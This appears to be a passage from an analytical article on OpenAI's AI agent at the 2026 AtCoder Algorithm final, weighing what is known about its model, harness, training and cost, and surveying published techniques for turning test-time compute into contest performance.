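Minaiev was in a good position to know all of this, and no public information contradicts him. But each of his claims is only a sentence long and leaves many questions unanswered.

### The model

The GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the flagship model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced their general release on 9 July, the day of the Algorithm final. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a small group of trusted partners had access from 26 June, and the company held back the wider release at the US government's request.

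OpenAI could therefore have entered GPT-5.6 itself. "Comparable to" suggests that the company entered something slightly different, such as another version of Sol, a copy with extra training, or a separate research model of about the same ability. But Minaiev may have been speaking loosely about a product that his employer had not yet released.

OpenAI's entry in the 2025 Heuristic final came with a similar description. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!)* (2025) called it a custom model "similar to OpenAI o3", an earlier reasoning model. The custom model was not available to the public.

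The name GPT-5.6 may not refer to one fixed system. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company made "many changes" after talks with the government. It is unclear whether it changed the models, their safeguards or the release plan.

The release page has no AtCoder result among its coding scores. These are the ones it does give for Sol, with a mathematics score for comparison:

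| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding Agent Index | A mix of coding-agent tasks | 80 | 76.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 64.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepSWE | Long engineering tasks in real codebases | 72.7% | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complex command-line work | 88.8% | 85.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 83% | 72.5% |

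The four coding benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in the Algorithm Division. They mostly test whether a model can navigate a large codebase and change it without breaking anything, whereas a World Tour Finals problem requires a lot of thought and a short program. FrontierMath is probably closer to what the agent had to do in Tokyo, and it is also where Sol improved most on its predecessor. Minaiev presumably had Sol in mind, but it would help to know for certain, since Luna, the cheapest of the three models, scored only 58.5% on FrontierMath.

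Anyone with the problem statements could try the released model on them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the day of the contest, too early for the original version to have memorised the solutions, so the test would be unusually clean. If Sol solved all five problems, Minaiev's description would seem about right. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the tester would be using a different harness and probably much less computing power.

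### The harness

Minaiev's description of the harness as "small" suggests that OpenAI did not write elaborate software for the contest, but it doesn't indicate how much hardware was running. Changing one number in a short program can make it start ten thousand copies of a model instead of ten.

A small harness can also make a large difference to the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes changing two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue. With OpenAI's harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level using the benchmark's official harness. Puzzle games are not algorithm problems, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that its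 model was better than its official score. But if two settings can make this much difference, knowing roughly which model the agent used gives only a limited idea of what the agent could do.

OpenAI also sells a feature that would fit Minaiev's description, the "ultra" setting in GPT-5.6. It coordinates four agents in parallel by default, and it raised Sol's score on Terminal-Bench from 88.8% to 91.9%. The contest harness could have been a larger version of this, or a simple loop that kept prompting the model for new solutions.

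The agent seems to have been simpler than o1-ioi, the system OpenAI entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi relied on hand-crafted strategies for using its test-time compute.

### Internet access

The claim that the agent had no internet access is the clearest of the four, though it does not rule out reference material or ready-made code stored alongside the model. Human contestants commonly bring their own code, so having standard routines would not have given the agent much of an advantage.

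Minaiev was presumably talking about what the model could access while it worked. Its programs still had to be submitted to AtCoder's judge and the verdicts returned to it. The harness or a person could have done this, and The Decoder doesn't report which.

It also does not report whether the agent could run its own code, though the agent very likely could. Running code would let it compare a fast program with a brute-force one (slow but reliably correct) on thousands of small inputs, and it would be odd for OpenAI to give that up in a contest it wanted to win.

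### Six months earlier

If Minaiev's last claim was about these five problems, "most" means at least three. OpenAI's system of January 2026 would then have failed on at least one problem besides D and E. That problem would be A, B or C, all of which the agent probably solved within an hour in July.

A system that solved at most two problems would have had to solve both D and E to beat tour1st's 4,300 points, which is hardly plausible if it failed on an easier problem. So if Minaiev is right, OpenAI would have lost the Algorithm final if it had taken place in January.

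The claim is plausible. An AI had solved a hard AtCoder Grand Contest problem in September 2025, so AI could already solve some problems at this level, and solving one or two of the five by January would be consistent with that. But this was an employee's estimate, given in conversation, and Minaiev may have been thinking of AtCoder finals problems in general. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the improvement might have come from a better model, a better harness, or OpenAI's willingness to spend more. Running a January model on the same five problems, with the July harness and the same amount of computing, would show how much was due to the model.

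### How OpenAI described its 2025 entries

OpenAI had already entered two of the best-known programming contests for students. The Decoder cites OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu as saying that the company's system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants at the 2025 IOI. That put it in the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier, when o1-ioi narrowly missed a bronze medal.

The ICPC World Finals followed in September 2025, and OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems but struggled with the hardest. The experimental model solved that one, which took nine submissions.

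OpenAI said much more about that entry than it has about the one in Tokyo. The ICPC column below also draws on statements by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad and Ahmed El-Kishky, both of which Willison recorded:

| | 2025 ICPC World Finals | 2026 Algorithm final |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | A model comparable to GPT-5.6 |
| Harness | No "bespoke" harness | A small harness |
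| Contest-specific training | None | Not reported |
| Internet access | None | None |
| Ability to run code | Yes, in an isolated environment | Not reported |
| Choice of submissions | By the experimental model | Not reported |
| Route to the judge | Directly to an official ICPC judge | Not reported |

Only the lack of internet access appears in both columns. The statements about the harness differ, but they don't necessarily conflict. "Bespoke" may have meant "built for this contest", in which case a general-purpose harness would have been allowed in 2025 too. Also, a setup in which one model picks from the work of two already does part of what a harness usually does.

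The 2025 account was also easier to check because GPT-5 was on sale at the time, and outsiders could give it the same problems to see whether it solved 11 of them. The model the agent used in Tokyo has no product name of its own.

OpenAI wrote that its models had competed "under ICPC oversight", but a commenter on a post by jonathanirvings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, wondered what exactly that oversight had involved. The same question could be asked about the AtCoder finals in Tokyo.

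### Training for the contest

The most important gap in the 2026 column is probably the missing statement about training. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had stressed the lack of contest-specific training in its earlier runs, but reports no such assurance for the AtCoder agent. OpenAI may have trained the agent for this kind of contest, or Minaiev may not have thought to mention that it hadn't.

Specialised training can help a great deal. Ginsburg reports that a small model's score on the 2025 IOI problems rose from 130 points to 291 after such training. The training used 22,000 selected programming problems, worked examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A company preparing for AtCoder could do the same with old AtCoder problems.

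Rohaninejad's assurance about the ICPC ruled out a model trained specifically for that contest, but not one that had practised on programming contests in general. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, but it doesn't list the problems they practise on. Programming problems suit this training because a computer can check the answers, so a general-purpose model may well have seen thousands of them.

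If OpenAI did train the agent for AtCoder, the result in Tokyo would still be valid, since the finalists had trained for AtCoder too, but it would be weaker evidence of what the same model can do outside AtCoder.

### Parallel runs and cost

The cost depends mostly on how many copies of the model ran at once, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed, but the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough estimate. OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that Sol produces. In its June preview, the company promised speeds of up to 750 tokens a second on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras.

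A single copy writing at that speed for seven hours would produce 750 × 25,200 = 18.9 million tokens, which would cost $567 at Sol's standard price. The total then grows with the number of copies:

| Copies running for all seven hours | Cost at $30 per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $567 |
| 10 | $5,670 |
| 100 | $56,700 |
| 1,000 | $567,000 |

This leaves out the charge for text that the model reads, and it assumes that the standard price applies at the highest speed. The table is useful only for showing how wide the range is, because the agent's model may have been more expensive to run than Sol, and OpenAI's prices for customers differ from its own computing costs.

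### Human involvement

It is also unclear whether anyone at OpenAI helped the agent during the seven hours. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reported that the 2025 entry ran entirely on its own for ten hours. AtCoder called the 2026 entry an "AI agent", which suggests that it also ran on its own, but AtCoder's contest page doesn't define the term or limit human help.

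There is no evidence that anyone helped the agent. An employee probably didn't supply the idea for E, since twelve of the world's best competitive programmers failed to find it. It is easier to imagine smaller interventions, such as moving all the computing to D once A, B and C were done, or restarting a run that had made no progress for an hour. Anyone who did that would have been making some of the decisions that a finalist has to make alone.

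### The submitted programs

AtCoder normally lets people read one another's programs after a contest, but searches did not find the agent's programs, so its methods can't be compared with the official solutions. OpenAI also has not released the agent's reasoning on D and E. By contrast, Google published its model's solutions after the 2025 ICPC.

The programs would show which method the agent used and whether maroonrk had intended it, but they would show less about how the agent found it. For instance, a correct program for the AGC 075 problem about halving numbers looks the same whether its author proved which exchanges are free or guessed the rule from a pattern. To tell whether the agent proved or guessed its method on D or E, someone would need its working notes from the hours before its program passed.

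## How can more computing during a contest solve harder problems?

OpenAI has not published the agent's harness. Minaiev described it only as small and as a way to scale up test-time compute. The best guide to how it might have worked is a few documented systems of the same general kind, including some of OpenAI's own, though the agent may differ from all of them.

### Longer reasoning

The simplest way to use more computing on a problem is to let the model think for longer. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and writing more lets it try an approach, find the flaw in it and try another.

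In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning and tested it during training on 456 contest problems. Each time the average length of its reasoning doubled, its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount. But the model was also getting more training as its reasoning grew longer, so the extra length may not explain all of the improvement.

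A standard model processes each new token in relation to every earlier one, so a text twice as long can need up to four times the computing. A harness can avoid some of this extra computing by spreading the work over many shorter runs.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same problem can produce different programs. Let p be the chance that one run produces a correct program. The run fails with probability 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

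1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.001, the model solves the problem once in a thousand runs on average. The chance of getting at least one correct program is then 9.5% with 100 runs, about 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000.

Real attempts are less independent than this because they come from the same model and share its weaknesses. If the model can't produce the idea a problem needs, p may be zero, in which case more attempts won't help.

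A model's average success rate on a set of problems doesn't show how many of them it could solve with more runs. Suppose the average is one success in a thousand runs. If the chance of success is 0.001 for every problem, 5,000 runs on each will solve nearly all of them. If the chance is 0.002 for half the problems and zero for the rest, the average is the same, but the model will never solve more than half.

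*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for a small, older model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts a 96% success rate after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model tended to fail on the same ones.

Training can help a model solve more problems with the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave their model 256 attempts at each problem before and after using reinforcement learning to improve its problem-solving. It found at least one correct program for just under 60% of the problems before this training and about 73% after it. Extra attempts are therefore not a full substitute for a better model. If OpenAI's January system had no chance of finding the idea behind D, running a thousand copies of it would not have helped.

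### Picking out the correct program

A correct program scores no points if the harness submits a different one. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the system selects it if one exists.

With p = 0.001, 10,000 runs produce about ten correct programs and 9,990 wrong ones. Suppose every correct program passes the harness's tests, but so do 1% of the wrong ones. About 110 programs pass, and one picked at random has only a 9% chance of being correct. Ten times as many runs would produce ten times as many passing programs, but that chance would stay the same. With tests that let through only one wrong program in 10,000, it would be 91%.

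Full feedback made this less of a problem in Tokyo because contestants could keep submitting after a rejection. A harness that submitted those 110 survivors in random order would average about nine rejections before its first acceptance.

Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, distinguish three ways repeated attempts can fail. The model may never write a correct program, the tests may not separate correct programs from wrong ones, or the selection rule may choose badly despite good tests. They also found that extra attempts can make up for a smaller model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 27.5% with eight attempts, while one with 32 billion solved 27.1% with one attempt. Both models are far weaker than the one OpenAI used in Tokyo.

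### Checking a fast program against a slow one

A harness can run candidate programs before submitting them, but it needs correct answers to check their outputs against. For small inputs, a brute-force program can compute those answers.

The AGC 075 problem about halving numbers has an easily missed case in which only g = 0 is possible. Suppose a fast program gets everything else right but allows other values of g in that case. For the lists 5, 5, 5, 6 and 0, 1, 2, 2, it prints 16. A brute-force program tries all 24 arrangements, finds that 12 of them reach the smallest total of 9, and prints 12. The mismatch exposes the error on an input small enough to work through by hand.

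A harness can repeat this comparison on thousands of random inputs, and some models do it unprompted. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows OpenAI's o3 writing a brute-force program for a string problem and comparing its output with that of its fast program on random strings of one to four letters. The model learned to do this during reinforcement learning, without OpenAI designing the check for it.

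Agreement on small inputs doesn't show that a program is fast enough or that it can handle large numbers. The pair-counting program whose total overflowed a 32-bit integer would pass every such test.

### Grouping programs by their outputs

On larger inputs the brute-force program takes too long, but a harness can still compare the candidates' outputs. If each input has only one right answer, all correct programs print the same output. Wrong programs often print different ones, so a large group of candidates with identical outputs is promising.

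A large group can also form because many attempts make the same mistake. Asking other models to judge the answers has a similar weakness. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

OpenAI's o1-ioi, its entry in the 2024 IOI, relied heavily on grouping. IOI problems consist of subtasks, which are easier or restricted versions worth part of the points, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI's engineers designed this procedure for each subtask:

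1. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs.
2. It wrote programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. The system kept 256 inputs that had each passed at least 75% of the checks.
3. The system ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using test results and a learned estimate of each program's quality, with a deduction for every program it had already submitted from a group.
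5. It submitted the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points with 50 submissions per problem. Choosing those submissions at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added 57. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362.14 without any selection, just enough for a gold medal. The 50 selected submissions therefore missed about 149 points that the system's candidate programs could have earned.

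o3 did better with much less machinery. OpenAI tested it on the same problems after the contest, giving it each full problem instead of separate subtasks. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computing. These scored 395.64.

This was partly because o3 did much of the checking itself. A stronger model can work with a simpler harness, which may be why a small harness was enough in Tokyo.

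### Learning from a failed attempt

Independent attempts make no use of what earlier attempts revealed. A harness can instead give the model its last program and evidence of what is wrong with it, then prompt it for a better one.

Zhang and colleagues compared having their model write separate programs and judge which was best with having it write one program, look for errors and rewrite it, for up to 16 rounds. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, separate attempts solved 45% of the problems and rewriting solved 49%. Rewriting levelled off at about 55%, but running 16 separate chains of rewriting reached 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem.

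The model had to find its own errors in this experiment, and it sometimes tried to correct a program that was already right. So when two programs got equally good reviews, the harness chose the one from the earlier round.

Rewrites have to happen one after another, but separate chains can run at the same time. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed OpenAI promised for GPT-5.6 Sol, one copy would need about 2.8 hours to write 7.6 million tokens. Sixteen copies sharing the work equally would need less than 11 minutes. In a seven-hour contest, that time saving is a strong reason to run many copies, even if each token helps slightly less.

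### GenCorrect and the 2026 IOI

GenCorrect, the method behind the IOI results that Ginsburg reports, combines many attempts with feedback from a real judge. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The harness discards those that don't compile and submits the ten that differ most from one another, so that the judge's verdicts cover a range of ideas.

The next prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and several of the earlier programs. The harness chooses these programs partly because they do well on different subtasks. The model can borrow from them or start again, and it focuses on a subtask where it can still gain points. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions that the IOI allows.

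On the 2025 IOI problems, the larger of Ginsburg's two models scored 343.9 after the first round and 502.0 after the fifth. A similar loop in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) scored 439.28 on the same problems with up to 2,000 generated programs and could reach 507.66 with up to 5,000.

How much extra rounds help seems to depend on the kind of feedback. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where a program gets full credit or none, Ginsburg's larger model solved an average of 9.0 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. AtCoder doesn't give partial credit either, so after a rejection on D or E, the agent would have had to work out for itself how close its program was to being correct.

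For the live run at the 2026 IOI, the team gave up some quality per attempt to get more attempts. They stored the model's parameters at lower precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as fast. In the last round, they went from 200 programs per problem to 1,000. The harness ran the programs on 100 test inputs written with the model's help, ranked the programs and submitted the top ten.

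This system scored 535.4 points, beating the best human's 498.27. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the human score and names the contestant as Xu Qiwen of China.

The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it. Ginsburg's team later ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the problems five times. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, the lowest of which would have placed it just behind Xu. The live score falls within that range, so it is hard to say how much the special adaptations helped.

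The system used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once. Its five rounds allowed for 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for all six. The total would be around 900 million tokens if each program took about 84,000, the model's average on the 2025 problems before the team lowered its precision. Generating that many tokens in seven hours would take roughly 48 copies of Sol running at top speed.

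### GrandCode's team of models

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GrandCode*, divide the work among several models that they trained for different jobs:

| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Main solver | Reasons about the problem and writes programs |
| Hypothesis model | Proposes facts about the problem that might lead to a solution |
| Summary model | Condenses long reasoning so that the solver can continue |
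| Test generator | Looks for inputs that break the candidate programs |

In the AGC 075 problem, a useful hypothesis would be that two different values can swap places for free only if they differ by one. GrandCode would test this hypothesis with a brute-force program on small inputs. If the program found a counterexample, the hypothesis model would use it to revise the hypothesis. Otherwise, the system would add the hypothesis to the solver's prompt.

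The hypothesis model's attempts tended to succeed or fail on the same problems. Its first hypothesis passed the tests on 52% of 200 problems, and at least one of five passed on 57%. If the five attempts had been independent, each with a 52% chance of passing, at least one would have passed on more than 97% of the problems.

The test generator looks for inputs on which two candidate programs give different answers, since at least one of the programs must be wrong. Li and colleagues tried it on 50 Codeforces problems. With a basic set of tests, the programs that passed were correct on 42 problems. Harder tests raised this to 48, and further tests based on the judge's rejections raised it to 50.

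GrandCode can also use programs that the judge rejects for being too slow. Such a program may well give correct answers, so the system can use it to check faster programs on inputs too large for brute force.

For easy problems, GrandCode writes a batch of programs and tests them. If that fails on a harder problem, it trains the solver during the contest, using the scores of its attempts at that one problem. This changes p, whereas repetition only increases k. On Li and colleagues' benchmark of 100 problems, training during the attempt raised the number solved from 81 to 85, and from 13 to 15 among the 20 hardest. The reinforcement learning they did beforehand had a larger effect, raising the total from 72 to 81 and the number solved among the 20 hardest from 7 to 13.

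GrandCode placed first in three Codeforces contests in March 2026. These wins are weaker evidence than the match in Tokyo because two of the contests were in a division for lower-rated contestants. Codeforces also has rules against AI-generated submissions, and the team waited until the human contestants had nearly finished before submitting its full set of solutions.

### Which of these would fit the agent's timeline?

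Repeated attempts alone could explain why the agent solved A, B and C early but needed about three hours for D. Suppose a harness completes 300 attempts an hour at each problem. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, the harness will almost certainly have a correct program within 20 minutes. If the chance is 0.1%, the probability of having one is 26% after one hour, 59% after three and 88% after seven. The rejected submissions for D and E would then be wrong programs that had passed the harness's own tests.

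Learning from failed attempts is also consistent with the results. The agent may have solved A, B and C in the first round and needed several more rounds for D and E. It would have learned little from the judge's verdicts, but if it could run code, it could have learned more by testing its programs against brute-force solutions. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a harness with hours available would do better by rewriting some of its programs than by making only separate attempts.

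A system like GrandCode would produce the same pattern because it saves the methods that use the most computing for hard problems. But Minaiev described a model with a small harness, which doesn't sound like GrandCode's several specialised models and training during the contest. A small harness could still have moved computing from A, B and C to the remaining problems. If it had started by dividing its computing equally among all five, D and E would each have had 2.5 times as much once A, B and C were done.

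More computing probably helps through some mixture of parallel attempts, self-testing and rewriting, because the strongest published systems combine them. The timeline of a single run isn't enough to tell which of these mechanisms mattered. Solve times from many hard problems, or from repeated runs on the same problems, would be more informative.
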